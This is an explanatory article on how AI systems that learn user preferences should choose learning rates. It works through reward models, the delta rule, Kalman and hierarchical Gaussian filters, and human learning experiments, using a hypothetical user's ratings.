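# How fast AI systems should update on drifting human preferences

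## What a learning rate is and what should determine it

A value-learning system is an AI system that uses feedback, choices or conversation to infer what a person or group wants, and acts on that inference. A chatbot that adapts to its users is a familiar example. Because people change, the system needs a rule for how far each new piece of evidence should move its estimate. In the simplest systems, the rule is a single number called the learning rate. After each observation, the system moves its estimate by that fraction of the gap between what it expected and what it observed.

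Suppose a user named Ruth rates the style of her assistant's answers once a day, from 0 to 10. The answers are short and blunt, and her ratings stay close to 8 for two weeks, then go 6, 7, 5, 8, 5 and 6 over the next six days. She may have started asking about subjects she doesn't know well and now want more explanation, which would be preference drift, a real change over time in what she wants. Or her taste may not have changed and she has just had a tiring week, in which case the low ratings are noise, moment-to-moment randomness that reflects no lasting change. The six ratings alone are not enough to distinguish drift from noise. If the assistant keeps its answers short, it risks serving a preference she no longer holds, but switching to long answers risks making it worse for her because of one bad week.

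### How the evidence arrives

Daily ratings are only one form of evidence. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) lists comparisons between two responses, rankings of several, numerical ratings and written critiques, and notes that comparisons remain common because they are simple and fit standard models of choice. Conversation supplies more evidence. Ruth may type "shorter, please" or repeat a question because the first answer was too thin. All of this is indirect evidence of what she wants. People judge under time pressure and from ambiguous instructions, and two reasonable people may disagree. They may also reward a confident answer that is wrong. Unlike random errors, a consistent bias of this kind doesn't average out, so no learning rate will remove it.

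To train on comparisons, developers usually build a reward model, a model that learns from human judgments to score an AI system's outputs. *Adaptive Margin RLHF via Preference over Preferences* (2025) gives the standard recipe. The reward model assigns one number to each pair of prompt and response, and training adjusts those numbers until they best explain which responses people picked. The link between scores and picks is the Bradley–Terry model, which *RENEW* (2026) traces to a 1952 paper by Bradley and Terry. If response A has score a and response B has score b, then

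P(A preferred to B) = exp(a) / (exp(a) + exp(b)) = 1 / (1 + exp(b − a))

Equal scores give a 50% chance of either choice. A gap of 1 gives the higher-scoring option a 73% chance, a gap of 2 gives 88%, and a gap of 3 gives 95%. Only the gap matters, so adding the same constant to every score changes nothing. Training a reward model is therefore logistic regression on score differences, as *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) puts it. It cautions that the formula is useful because it gives a simple training objective, not because it captures every reason why preferences vary.

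The formula leaves out the date of each comparison. Carroll, Foote and colleagues (2024), in *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions*, point out that existing alignment methods model human preferences with a single, static reward function. Suppose Ruth makes 100 comparisons between short and long answers in March and picks the short one 90 times, then makes another 100 in April and picks the short one 40 times. The true score gap has gone from about 2.2 in favour of short answers to 0.4 in favour of long ones. A reward model trained on both months together fits 130 short choices out of 200, or 65%, which gives a gap of about 0.6 in favour of short answers. It treats her change as noise and represents her as having a mild, steady preference for short answers, which she had in neither month.

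Pooling preferences across people has the same effect. *A Markov Chain Approach to Preference Alignment* (2026) criticizes the usual methods for assuming a single reward function for everyone's aggregated preferences, even though annotators differ. So a reward model trained this way cannot distinguish one person who changed her mind from two people who disagreed all along.

A well-chosen learning rate would not settle whether a system should follow a person's earlier or later preferences when they conflict. Carroll and colleagues describe a user, Alice, who asks her assistant to refuse all her future requests for unhealthy food and later tells it to forget that and order fast food. A well-tuned estimate could track what Alice wants today, but whether that should overrule her earlier request is a separate, moral question.

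### Three places where an update can happen

Evidence can change an assistant's behaviour through the model's weights, a stored profile of the user, or the developer's written specification. These change at very different speeds.

The weights are the numbers inside the model that training adjusts. Changing them affects every user of that model at once. For example, on 29 October 2026, OpenAI made GPT-6 in ChatGPT more concise and less flattering for people on its free and Go plans, according to company notes collected in Releasebot's *OpenAI Models Updates & Release Notes* (2026). Between such releases the weights do not change, so the learning rate at this level is effectively zero. Ruth's ratings also have almost no effect here unless a great many other people shift the same way. A change that suits the average user will still annoy some others. Axios' *OpenAI makes default ChatGPT more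 personal* (2026) warned that even subtle changes to a chatbot's tone can trigger backlash.

A stored profile belongs to one person, so it is the natural place to track Ruth, but it can go badly out of date. ChatGPT's first memory feature, from April 2024, saved facts when the user gave a strong cue, such as asking it to remember a trip. According to OpenAI's help page, these saved memories stay until the user deletes them. Each one therefore has a learning rate of 1 when it is written and 0 afterward. OpenAI admitted in *Dreaming*, its June 2026 announcement of a new memory system, that saved memories tended to go stale and become incorrect. According to Thurrott, the company also said that they could contradict one another. In the new system, a background process reviews past conversations and revises the profile over time, so a note that the user is going to Singapore in July becomes,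 after July, a note that they went.

The written specification changes most deliberately, because people update it. OpenAI's Model Spec is a public document that sets out how its models should behave. Staff revise it in response to public criticism, problems found in testing, and what they learn about users' preferences. OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) says that the company usually aims for behaviour zero to three months ahead of the present, and that training may lag behind the text. It also lets tone and style follow implicit signals from the user, but allows truthfulness and objectivity to shift only on explicit instruction, since such defaults "shouldn't quietly drift based on vibes". The learning rate from Ruth's hints can therefore be substantial for prose style, but should be zero for whether the model tells her the truth.

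The revision of 29 October 2026 went further in this direction. KIberblick's *OpenAIs Model Spec regelt jetzt das Erinnern* (2026) reports that OpenAI dropped most of its detailed style rules so that style could follow users' preferences more closely. Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026) describes a new subsection on how the model should use conversations and memories to understand what a person wants. For a question like Ruth's, much of the decision now depends on what is inferred about her preferences from context rather than on the specification, so the speed of that inference matters more than it did.

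### The delta rule

The simplest rule for revising an estimate is the delta rule:

new estimate = old estimate + K × (observation − old estimate)

The term in brackets is the prediction error, the difference between what the system observed and what it expected. K is the learning rate, between 0 and 1. Bruckner, Heekeren and Nassar (2025), in *Understanding learning through uncertainty and bias*, point out that this takes little computation or memory, because the learner stores a single number and corrects it by a fraction of each error.

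If Ruth's estimate starts at 8, her six ratings move it to 7.8, 7.7, 7.4, 7.5, 7.3 and 7.1 with K = 0.1, and to 6.8, 6.9, 5.8, 7.1, 5.8 and 5.9 with K = 0.6. The final estimate with K = 0.1 still suggests that she is fairly happy with short answers. With K = 0.6, the estimate drops by about two points overall, but it also rises by more than a point after her single rating of 8 and falls back the next day.

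Rearranging the rule shows where the difference comes from. The new estimate equals (1 − K) times the old estimate plus K times the latest observation. The old estimate was itself a blend of the same kind, and so on back. Substituting each estimate into the next gives

estimate = K × latest + K(1 − K) × one before + K(1 − K)² × two before + …

plus a remnant of the starting value, which shrinks towards nothing. The delta rule is thus an exponentially fading average of everything observed so far, even though the system keeps no record of the past. At K = 0.1 the weights run 0.1, 0.09, 0.081, and the last ten ratings together carry about 65% of the total. At K = 0.6 the last three carry 94%. *Causal adaptive intensity estimation for non-stationary point processes* (2026) converts the rate into a memory length: −1/ln(1 − K) observations, the age at which an observation's weight has fallen to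 about 37% of its original size. That comes to 9.5 ratings for K = 0.1 and 1.1 for K = 0.6.

If Ruth's taste never changed, the best estimate of it would be the plain mean of all her ratings. Adding the nth rating to a mean is a delta rule with a learning rate of 1/n, so the tenth rating moves the mean by a tenth of the prediction error, and the thousandth by a thousandth. Assuming fixed preferences therefore means letting the learning rate fall towards zero, and the longer someone has used the system, the harder it becomes for them to change its estimate of their taste.

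### The Kalman filter

To find the best K one needs some account of how the target moves. The standard starting point is a random walk, in which Ruth's true taste takes a small random step each day:

today's taste = yesterday's taste + step, where the steps have variance q

today's rating = today's taste + noise, where the noise has variance r

Here q measures volatility, or how fast the tracked quantity really changes, and r measures noise. The Kalman filter is the optimal way to track such a target when both kinds of randomness follow a bell curve. *A simple model for learning in volatile environments* (Piray and Daw, 2020) sets out its equations for psychologists, and the derivation takes only a few lines.

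Let w be the variance of the system's error after yesterday's rating. Overnight Ruth's taste takes another step, so by morning the uncertainty has grown to p = w + q. Now her new rating arrives, with error variance r. The system holds two independent estimates of the same thing, and the best blend weights each in inverse proportion to its variance. The weight on the new rating is therefore

K = p / (p + r)

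which is exactly the learning rate in the delta rule. The blend is more certain than the morning's estimate, and its variance is (1 − K)p.

After enough days the uncertainty added overnight and the uncertainty removed by each rating come into balance, and w stops changing. Then p = (1 − K)p + q, which simplifies to p = q/K. Rearranging the formula for K gives p = rK/(1 − K). Setting the two equal,

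K² / (1 − K) = q / r

In *Exponentially weighted estimands and the exponential family*, Donker van Heel and Shephard (2025) give the solution in closed form: K = (−s + √(s² + 4s)) / 2, where s = q/r. They also show that once K has settled, the Kalman filter is the exponentially fading average described above.

The rate depends only on the ratio of volatility to noise. For several ratios, the table gives the rate, the memory length and the typical size of the remaining error. That error is typically √K times the typical size of the noise.

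| q/r | Learning rate K | Memory length (ratings) | Typical error ÷ typical noise |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0.0025 | 0.049 | 20 | 0.22 |
| 0.01 | 0.095 | 10 | 0.31 |
| 0.1 | 0.27 | 3.2 | 0.52 |
| 1 | 0.62 | 1.0 | 0.79 |

The noise variance is four times larger in the first row than in the second, with the other inputs equal, and the rate is about half as large. When q/r is small, K is close to the square root of q/r, so the rate changes less than proportionally with either quantity.

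Suppose Ruth's ratings scatter by about one point around her true taste. If that taste typically moves by a tenth of a point a day, q/r is 0.01, the right learning rate is close to 0.1, and the slow estimate of 7.1 is about right. If it typically moves by a full point a day, q/r is 1, and the fast estimate of 5.9 is the one to believe. The same six ratings can support either estimate, depending on how quickly we assume her taste changes.

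How much does a wrong rate cost? For a random walk and any fixed K, the variance of the error settles at

((1 − K)²q + K²r) / (K(2 − K))

The part with q is the error from lag, the distance by which an estimate trails a moving target. The part with r is the error from responding to noise. When r = 1 and q = 0.01, the best rate is 0.095. Compared with that rate, a rate of 0.05 raises the error variance by 24%, and a rate of 0.2 raises it by 35%. Rates of 0.01 and 0.62 each make it about five times as large. A developer can therefore be off by a factor of two without much harm, but being off by a factor of ten in either direction makes the estimate much worse.

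The filter also gives sensible weights when K has not settled. With a new user the system knows almost nothing, so the first rating gets a weight of nearly 1. For q/r = 0.01 the weights then fall to 0.50, 0.34, 0.26 and 0.21, and they reach about 0.10 by the twentieth rating. Uncertainty grows by q each day whether or not Ruth rates anything, so a rating that comes thirty days after her last one should get a weight of 0.28, about three times the usual. For the same reason, a saved memory should lose weight as it ages rather than keep its full weight for years.

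### Small steps and sudden jumps

The random walk suits preferences that change gradually, as when Ruth learns a subject and needs less explanation each week. Other changes are sudden, as when she starts a new job and from Monday reads everything on her phone between meetings. Statisticians call a sudden jump after a long stable period a change point.

A fixed learning rate handles jumps badly. Wilson, Nassar and Gold (2013), in *A Mixture of Delta-Rules Approximation to Bayesian Inference in Change-Point Problems*, use a made-up stock whose price varies around a mean of $10, with a variance of 1, until the mean jumps to $20. A delta rule with a learning rate (K) of 0.2 estimates the mean very well before the jump but undervalues the stock for days afterwards. Each day's price closes, on average, only 20% of the remaining gap, so the estimate takes eleven days to get within a dollar of the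 new mean. With K = 0.8, the estimate would be within 40 cents, on average, after two days. But while the mean is stable, its typical error would be 82 cents, compared with 33 cents for K = 0.2.

Models built for change points avoid the compromise by letting the rate move. In the version that *Catecholaminergic Regulation of Learning Rate in a Dynamic Environment* uses, each observation yields a probability Ω that a jump has just happened, and the learning rate is

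Ω + (1 − Ω)τ

where τ is the learner's uncertainty about its current estimate as a share of its total uncertainty about the next observation, much like the Kalman filter's K. With τ = 0.1, an unremarkable observation with Ω = 0.02 gets a weight of 0.12. A shocking one with Ω = 0.9 gets 0.91, and the old estimate all but disappears. The cost is that a single freak observation can pass for a jump. If Ruth hits the wrong button once, a model like this may throw out two weeks of good evidence, and will need further ratings to find its way back.

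The Kalman filter has the opposite weakness. Its learning rate depends only on q, r and the timing of the ratings, not on their values. Suppose a filter has settled at K = 0.095 with an estimate of 8, and Ruth then gives ten zeros in a row. Anyone looking at the ratings would conclude by the third or fourth day that something had happened, but the filter's estimate only falls to 2.9 by the tenth, and the eleventh zero will get the same weight of 0.095 as the first.

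### When volatility and noise are unknown

All of these calculations took q and r as given. Piray and Daw call constant, known step variance a critical assumption of the Kalman filter, but for human preferences the variance is neither constant nor known. A developer sees Ruth's ratings but not her taste, so both variances have to be estimated from her ratings. One pair of values also won't suit all her preferences, because whether she is vegetarian probably changes less than once a decade, while what she wants for dinner changes daily.

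The variances can also change over time. Ruth's taste may stay the same for a year and then shift a lot in the month she changes jobs, so the learning rate should be low, then high, then low again. Her ratings may also get noisier as the novelty wears off and she taps whatever is nearest. Hierarchical volatility models handle a changing q by adding a second level that estimates how fast the tracked quantity is moving and sets the learning rate of the level below accordingly. An experiment published in 2007 suggested that people do something similar. But such a model has to learn from prediction errors, and large errors are ambiguous. Ten surprising ratings in a row might mean that Ruth is changing faster than before, in which case K should go up, or that her ratings have become less reliable, in which case it should go down.

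## The 2007 experiment on human learning rates, and the models built on it

Before 2007 there was little direct evidence that people learn faster when what they are learning about changes faster. Behrens, Woolrich and colleagues tested this with a gambling game in *Learning the value of information in an uncertain world*. Eighteen people chose repeatedly between a blue and a green rectangle. On each trial one colour was correct, and a player who picked it won the number of points shown on it. Blue's points varied at random between 0 and 100, and green's were always 100 minus blue's. Players saw both numbers before choosing, so they only had to learn how likely blue was to be correct.

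In the 120-trial stable phase, blue was correct 75% of the time. In the 170-trial volatile phase, the chance that blue was correct switched between 80% and 20% every 30 or 40 trials. Nine players started with the stable phase and nine with the volatile phase.

Because the points varied, each choice revealed something about the player's current estimate of the odds. If blue offers 37 points and green 63, for example, a player should pick blue only if they think its chance of winning is above 63%. A long run of choices shows how fast the estimate moves. Behrens and colleagues fitted a delta rule to each player's choices in the later part of each phase. They also fitted two numbers for how the player turned estimates into choices: how much weight the player gave to probability relative to points, and how consistently the player took the better option.

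Learning rates were higher in the volatile phase (paired t(17) = 2.91). The reported P < 0.005 matches a one-sided test; a two-sided test gives just under 0.01. The average increase was about 0.7 times the standard deviation of the individual increases. If those increases follow a bell curve, roughly a quarter of people would show no increase. So the result is decent evidence that volatility raises learning rates on average, but weak evidence that it does so for any particular person.

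The result is harder to interpret because noise fell when volatility rose. The variance of a yes/no outcome with probability p is p(1 − p), which is 0.19 at the stable phase's 75% and 0.16 at the volatile phase's 80% or 20%. Payzan-LeNestour and Bossaerts (2011), in *Risk, Unexpected Uncertainty, and Estimation Uncertainty*, criticized the task for this and wrote that it masked the full effect of volatility. The Kalman filter suggests that it instead exaggerated the effect, since less noise also calls for a higher learning rate. Some of the increase in learning rate may therefore have been a response to the lower noise. That share is probably small, because a 15% fall in noise variance raises the best rate by only about 8% when the rate is low.

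### A learner with three unknowns

Behrens and colleagues also wanted to know whether people raised their learning rates by the right amount. For that they built an ideal learner, which uses Bayes' rule to track three unknowns: the chance of blue (b), the volatility of that chance (v, on a logarithmic scale), and a constant c that sets how fast the volatility itself can change. From one trial to the next, the learner assumes that

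next b = a draw from a distribution between 0 and 1, centred on the current b, with width exp(v)

next v = a draw from a bell curve centred on the current v, with variance exp(c)

The learner stores a grid of probabilities with one cell for every combination of b, v and c. All cells start out equal. After each trial it spreads the probability across neighbouring values of v, as far as c allows, and then across neighbouring values of b, as far as v allows. It then multiplies each cell by the probability that the cell's b gave to the colour that came up, and rescales the grid so that everything sums to one. In symbols, with primes for the new values,

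P(b′, v′, c | all outcomes) ∝ P(latest outcome | b′) × ∫∫ P(b′ | b, v′) P(v′ | v, c) P(b, v, c | earlier outcomes) dv db

The old grid contains everything the learner needs from the past, so it never has to go back to earlier trials.

This procedure has no explicit learning rate, but its effective learning rate is higher when many values of b are still plausible, because a new outcome then moves the estimate of b further. Surprises make more values plausible. Suppose blue's chance has long been 75% and green then comes up five times in a row. The probability of that run is about 0.001 if blue's chance is still 75%, and 0.33 if it has dropped to 20%. Even if the odds were 49 to 1 against a drop before the run, they are about 7 to 1 in favour after it. Cells with a high v give such drops much more probability than cells with a low v, so the run shifts probability towards high volatility.

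After 120 stable trials in the real sequence, the learner put nearly all its probability close to b = 0.75 and at low volatility. Fifteen trials after the chance of blue fell to 20%, it had split its probability between two explanations, that nothing had changed and that blue had become unlikely. After another 25 trials, it had settled on the low chance of blue but still gave weight to high volatility, so it would react faster to the next switch. An assistant that tracked Ruth this way would stay more responsive for some time after she changed her mind once.

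When Behrens and colleagues fitted the delta rule to the ideal learner's choices, the fitted learning rates were within one standard error of the human averages in both phases. They then compared how well several models predicted people's choices. Their supplement also gives results for close choices, where the expected winnings from the two colours differed by less than 5 points and guessing would be right half the time.

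| Model | Fitted learning rates | Fitted choice parameters | All choices predicted | Close choices predicted | Log likelihood |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Ideal learner, gradual change | 0 | 36 | 87% | 76% | −1432 |
| Ideal learner, sudden jumps | 0 | 36 | 87% | 76% | −1435 |
| One learning rate per person | 18 | 36 | 85% | 69% | −1516 |
| One learning rate per person and phase | 36 | 72 | 86% | 73% | −1478 |

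The ideal learner did best, although nobody had tuned its learning to the data. It beat even the model with two rates per person, which already allows for faster learning in the volatile phase. This suggests that people's rates also changed within a phase. But the lead over that model was three percentage points on the close choices and one point overall, so the paper's claim that people estimate and use volatility "optimally" is safer as a claim about average behavior in this game.

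The experiment could not show what kind of change people expect. The chance of blue changed in jumps, but a learner that assumed gradual drift did as well as one that assumed jumps, and the two predicted different choices on only 9 of 580 trials. This is mildly encouraging for developers, because a model that assumes the wrong kind of change can still get the learning rate about right.

The instructions helped players by telling them that the chance of each colour depended on recent outcomes. Payzan-LeNestour and Bossaerts varied the instructions in a harder game with six options. When players were not told about the jumps, a Bayesian learner explained their choices no better than simple reinforcement learning did, and exit questionnaires showed that these players had not noticed the jumps. People may adjust their learning rates well only when they already suspect that things can change,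 or when the game is as simple as choosing between blue and green.

### The signal in the anterior cingulate cortex

In a second experiment in the same paper, Behrens and colleagues scanned the brains of 20 people as they played a shorter version of the game, with 60 stable trials and 60 volatile ones that had a switch every 20 trials. They dropped two people, one for rapid head motion and one for extreme readings, which left 18. For each trial, they calculated the ideal learner's volatility estimate from the outcomes the person had seen, and looked for brain areas whose activity rose and fell with it.

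The researchers found a signal that followed estimated volatility in the anterior cingulate cortex, a region on the inner surface of the frontal lobes that earlier work had linked to monitoring the results of actions. The signal followed volatility during the three seconds when the outcome was on the screen, which is when a learner has to decide how much weight to give it, but not while people were choosing or waiting. Ten other explanations, including reaction time, errors and the size of the prediction error, could not account for it. The researchers set their statistical threshold specifically for the anterior cingulate, where they expected the effect, though no region elsewhere would have passed it.

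People with a stronger volatility signal in this region also had higher learning rates, averaged over both phases. The signal accounted for 27% of the variation in learning rates between people (r² = 0.27), but with 18 people, the 95% interval runs from under 1% to about 63%. Because the learning rates are averages, the correlation doesn't show that people with a stronger signal adjusted more when volatility changed.

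In the scanner experiment, which had less than half as many trials, the increase in learning rates from the stable to the volatile phase was only a trend. The researchers caution that the brain signal doesn't show that the anterior cingulate calculates or stores the volatility estimate, because the signal appeared only when outcomes were on the screen. It does fit an earlier finding that macaques with damage to this region base each choice on the most recent outcome alone, as if their learning rate were fixed near 1.

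### The hierarchical Gaussian filter

The ideal learner is impractical for everyday use because it needs numerical integration over a five-dimensional grid for every observation, and it doesn't allow for differences between people. *A Bayesian Foundation for Individual Learning Under Uncertainty* (Mathys, Daunizeau and colleagues, 2011) replaced the grid with a few lines of arithmetic and added parameters that can differ from person to person. The resulting model became known as the hierarchical Gaussian filter. *Uncertainty in perception and the Hierarchical Gaussian Filter* (Mathys, Lomakina and colleagues, 2014) extended it to any number of levels.

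For ratings like Ruth's, two levels are enough. The lower level is her taste, which takes a random step every day. The upper level is a number h that sets the size of those steps:

q = exp(κh + ω)

Here q is the step variance from the Kalman filter, ω is its baseline on a logarithmic scale, and κ sets how strongly the upper level affects the lower one. The exponential keeps q positive for any value of h. The number h follows its own random walk, with a fixed step variance ϑ.

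When a rating arrives, the filter computes q from the current h and runs the usual Kalman step, with p = w + q and K = p / (p + r), where r is again the noise variance. The step moves the estimate of Ruth's taste from m to m′ and its error variance from w to w′ = (1 − K)p. The filter then compares how far the estimate moved with what the old volatility implied:

D = (w′ + (m′ − m)²) / p − 1

Mathys and colleagues call D the volatility prediction error. If q is right, D averages zero. A large change in the estimate makes it positive, and small changes make it negative. Finally the filter moves h in proportion to D:

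h′ = h + κgD / (2π)

The factor g is q/p, the share of the morning's uncertainty that comes from possible change overnight. When the filter still knows little about Ruth, w is large and g is small, so a surprise hardly moves the volatility estimate. The number π is the precision of the new volatility estimate, meaning one divided by its variance. In the original version, with s for the variance of h before the update,

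π = 1/(s + ϑ) + κ²g(g + (2g − 1)D) / 2

So the filter has one learning rate for Ruth's taste and another for the volatility of that taste. To handle ratings at irregular intervals, it multiplies q and ϑ by the time since the last rating.

The formula for π has a serious flaw. For the filter that had settled at K = 0.095, with an estimate of 8, q = 0.01, r = 1 and κ = 1, a rating of 0 from Ruth lowers her estimated taste by 0.76, which makes D about 5.4. If the variance s + ϑ is 1, the volatility estimate rises by 38%, which seems reasonable after one odd rating. If the variance is 4, the same rating multiplies the volatility estimate by about 270. If the variance is 5, π is negative, and the program stops with an error because a variance cannot be negative.

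This happens because the method approximates a curve by a parabola, and after a big surprise the curve can bend the wrong way at the point where the parabola touches it. Piray and Daw hit the problem in 82 of 1,000 simulated runs, even though they gave the filter the true parameters. Mathys, Legrand and colleagues (2026) repaired it in *Robust volatility updates for Hierarchical Gaussian Filtering*. They fit one parabola after leaving out the part of the curve that bends the wrong way, fit a second near where another peak can appear, and average the two according to how well each location explains the data. In the case with a variance of 4, the repaired rule multiplies Ruth's volatility by about 6 instead of 270. When they tried 32,761 parameter settings on one series of 320 observations, the old rule crashed on 23% of them and the new one on none. The crashes came at high volatility and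 after large surprises, conditions in which a system tracking a user who has changed her mind would need the filter to work.

The filter has described people's learning fairly well. In *Computations of uncertainty mediate acute stress responses in humans*, de Berker, Rutledge and colleagues (2016) showed 45 people one of two rocks on each trial and asked them to predict whether a snake was under it. They got a painful electric shock whenever there was one. The odds of a snake changed every 26 to 38 trials. The filter explained the guesses better than a fixed learning rate did, and by their estimate it was the best of three models for 82% of people. Psychiatric researchers have used such models to look for differences in how patients learn, with mixed results. Bruckner and colleagues review studies in which anxious people adjusted poorly to volatility, and later studies that found no link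 between anxiety and learning rates.

For preferences, the most useful extension may be a shared upper level. *The generalized Hierarchical Gaussian Filter* (Weber, Waade and colleagues, 2023) describes a model in which one volatility estimate can feed several tracked quantities at once. If Ruth starts a new job, her tastes in length, tone and level of detail may all shift in the same week. With a shared estimate, a surprise about length would speed up learning about tone, whereas with separate estimates the system would have to detect the change one preference at a time.

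### The volatile Kalman filter

Piray and Daw traced the hierarchical Gaussian filter's trouble to the exponential, which makes the extra approximation necessary. Their volatile Kalman filter keeps the step variance positive without an exponential or any other transformation, by multiplying the inverse of the variance each day by a random positive number that averages 1. However, it has only two levels, while Mathys and colleagues' filter can have any number.

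The filter keeps three numbers: the estimate m, its error variance w and a volatility estimate v. It runs the same Kalman step with v in place of q, and then updates v by a delta rule:

v′ = v + λ × ((m′ − m)² + w + w′ − 2(1 − K)w − v)

The terms before the final v estimate the squared step that Ruth's taste has just taken. The constant λ, between 0 and 1, is the learning rate for volatility, and with λ = 0 the ordinary Kalman filter comes back. Since w′ = (1 − K)(w + v), the rule simplifies to

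v′ = v + λ × ((m′ − m)² − K(v − w))

The square of the filter's own movement, m′ − m, raises the volatility estimate, so one large movement counts for far more than several small ones.

The table shows the filter applied to Ruth's ratings, starting from the same settled state as before (m = 8, w = 0.095, v = 0.01, r = 1) and with λ = 0.1. She gives three ordinary ratings, then changes her mind completely and gives only zeros. The last column shows the ordinary Kalman filter with its fixed rate of 0.095.

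| Day | Rating | K | Estimate | Volatility estimate | Estimate at fixed rate |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 9 | 0.10 | 8.10 | 0.012 | 8.10 |
| 2 | 7 | 0.10 | 7.99 | 0.014 | 7.99 |
| 3 | 8 | 0.10 | 7.99 | 0.014 | 7.99 |
| 4 | 0 | 0.10 | 7.17 | 0.082 | 7.23 |
| 5 | 0 | 0.16 | 6.06 | 0.21 | 6.54 |
| 6 | 0 | 0.27 | 4.45 | 0.46 | 5.92 |
| 7 | 0 | 0.42 | 2.57 | 0.81 | 5.36 |
| 8 | 0 | 0.55 | 1.15 | 0.99 | 4.85 |
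| 9 | 0 | 0.61 | 0.45 | 1.01 | 4.39 |
| 10 | 0 | 0.62 | 0.17 | 0.99 | 3.97 |

On day 4 the zero gets only an ordinary weight, because K depends on the previous day's volatility estimate, v. The estimate of Ruth's taste drops by 0.82, and adding a tenth of the square of that drop (0.67) raises v from 0.014 to 0.082. On day 5 the higher v raises K to 0.16, so the taste estimate moves further, which raises v again. By day 8 the filter is within about a point of Ruth's new taste, while the fixed-rate filter is still nearly five points away. After that the daily changes in the taste estimate shrink, and on day 10 v begins to fall.

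It doesn't fall very far, though, because in the simplified formula v rises whenever it is smaller than w, even if every rating matches the estimate. On days 1 to 3, when nothing unusual happened, v rose by almost half. With perfectly steady ratings, the filter settles only when v and w are both half the noise variance, which means K = 0.5. Ordinary noise pushes K higher. If a user's taste drifts with a variance of 0.01, a rate of 0.5 makes the error variance about three and a half times as large as it needs to be. A smaller λ delays the climb but does not prevent it.

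The cause is a shortcut in the volatility update. Today's rating is also evidence about what Ruth wanted yesterday, but the update uses yesterday's estimate as it stood before the rating arrived. The corrected rule raises v only when the squared prediction error exceeds its expected size, p + r. It has no floor at 0.5, but with the same λ it would raise v by only about 7% on day 4, so it would also lose most of the quick reaction. The hierarchical Gaussian filter has no such floor because its D averages zero when the volatility estimate is right.

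Piray and Daw's tests would not have revealed this. On simulated data, the volatile Kalman filter's errors were only 2.7% larger than those of a near-exact method that uses 10,000 random samples, compared with 21.4% for the hierarchical Gaussian filter in the runs that didn't crash. But they tested each filter on data generated by its own model, and the volatile Kalman filter's data began with a volatility equal to the noise variance. At that volatility, the best learning rate is about 0.6, which is above the floor.

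They also fitted a version for yes/no feedback to two existing sets of human choices. Of four models, it best described 37 of 44 people in one experiment and 102 of 161 in the other. The ordinary Kalman filter ranked second in the second experiment, where it best described about 30% of people. Their learning rates fell over time but did not respond to volatility. The fitted learning rates rose after a change in the odds for 91% of people in the first experiment and 64% in the second. The model is built to raise its learning rate after surprises, so these percentages are weaker evidence than the 2007 experiment's separate fits for each phase.

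### A noise level fixed in advance

Both filters take the noise variance, r, as given and don't revise it as ratings come in. Suppose Ruth's taste stays at 5 but her ratings become erratic, and she gives 9, 1, 9, 1, 9 and 1. Their variance around 5 is 16. If the noise variance really is 16 and her taste still moves with a variance of 0.01, the right learning rate is about 0.025, a quarter of what it was. The volatile Kalman filter, still running with r = 1, raises its learning rate instead. Each swing of its estimate raises v, which makes the next swing larger, and after six ratings K has climbed from 0.095 to 0.45. The filter now responds to her noise almost as strongly as it did to her real change of mind. Someone could also make a system overreact on purpose by giving it erratic ratings.

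Piray and Daw acknowledge this limitation, noting that people often have to learn the noise level too, and that tracking both quantities at once is substantially harder.

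## Telling real change from noise: a 2021 model and the tests on people since

Volatility and noise both make ratings vary more, but the order of the ratings helps to tell the two apart. If Ruth's taste has changed, tomorrow's rating should stay near today's, whereas if today's rating was a slip, tomorrow's should return to her earlier level.

For the random walk with noise, the change from one rating to the next is

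today's rating − yesterday's rating = today's step + today's noise − yesterday's noise

The three terms are independent, so these differences have variance q + 2r. Neighbouring differences also share a term. Yesterday's noise enters today's difference with a minus sign and yesterday's difference with a plus sign, so the covariance of the two, which measures how far they move together, is −r. Two quantities that a system can measure therefore give it both unknowns:

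r = −covariance

q = variance + 2 × covariance

Suppose one user has q = 0.1 and r = 1, and another has q = 1.9 and r = 0.1. The day-to-day differences in their ratings have the same variance, 2.1, but the right learning rate is about 0.27 for the first user and 0.95 for the second. We can tell the users apart by the covariance, which is −1 for the first (a correlation of −0.48) and −0.1 for the second (a correlation of −0.05).

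Three weeks of daily ratings would usually be enough to tell these two users apart, because a correlation estimated from 20 differences is typically off by about 0.2. Users whose correlations are closer are much harder to separate. With r = 1, a user with q = 0.01 needs a rate of 0.095 and a user with q = 0.1 needs 0.27, but their correlations are −0.498 and −0.476. A system that used only neighbouring differences would need more than 4,000 of them to separate those correlations by two standard errors. A method that uses the whole series needs roughly 60, because slow drift shows up over weeks.

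Ruth's six low ratings (6, 7, 5, 8, 5 and 6) show the same weakness. They alternately rise and fall, which suggests noise. The formulas give a negative estimate of q, which is common in short series even though q itself can't be negative. Yet the six ratings average 6.2, well below her earlier 8, and such a shift barely affects the differences between neighbouring ratings.

### Two explanations that compete

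Piray and Daw (2021), in *A model for learning based on the joint estimation of stochasticity and volatility*, built a learner that estimates volatility and noise (their "stochasticity") together. The exact calculation would take too long, so they used a particle filter, which keeps many guesses called particles. Each particle has its own values of q and r and runs an ordinary Kalman filter with them. When an observation arrives, particles that gave it a high probability gain weight and the others lose it. Each particle's q and r also shift slightly at random between observations, so the filter can follow changes in either. Its overall estimate is the weighted average across particles.

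Suppose there are just two particles, with the values of q and r from the two users above. Both have settled on an estimate of 8 for Ruth, and she gives a 4. That rating alone favours the high-volatility particle by about 6 to 1, because that particle allows for larger prediction errors. Its prediction for her next rating is now about 4.2, while the high-noise particle's is 6.9. If she gives another 4, the odds rise to about 110 to 1 in favour of change. If she goes back to 8, the odds become 4 to 1 in favour of noise.

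Statisticians call this competition "explaining away". The more variability the filter attributes to noise, the less it attributes to volatility. Piray and Daw tested the filter on simulated random walks with a volatility of 0.5 or 1.5 and a noise variance of 1 or 3, in all four combinations. It tracked both correctly on average, raising its learning rate when volatility was higher and lowering it when noise was higher.

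### What happens when one explanation is missing

Piray and Daw then disabled one estimate at a time. A simpler calculation shows what goes wrong when a noise-blind learner always assumes r = 1 and a change-blind learner always assumes q = 0.5. The first adjusts q, and the second adjusts r, until its model matches the variance of the differences. The table gives the learning rates they would settle on in the four simulated conditions.

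| True q | True r | Right rate | Noise-blind learner | Change-blind learner |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0.5 | 1 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| 0.5 | 3 | 0.33 | 0.84 | 0.33 |
| 1.5 | 1 | 0.69 | 0.69 | 0.43 |
| 1.5 | 3 | 0.50 | 0.86 | 0.31 |

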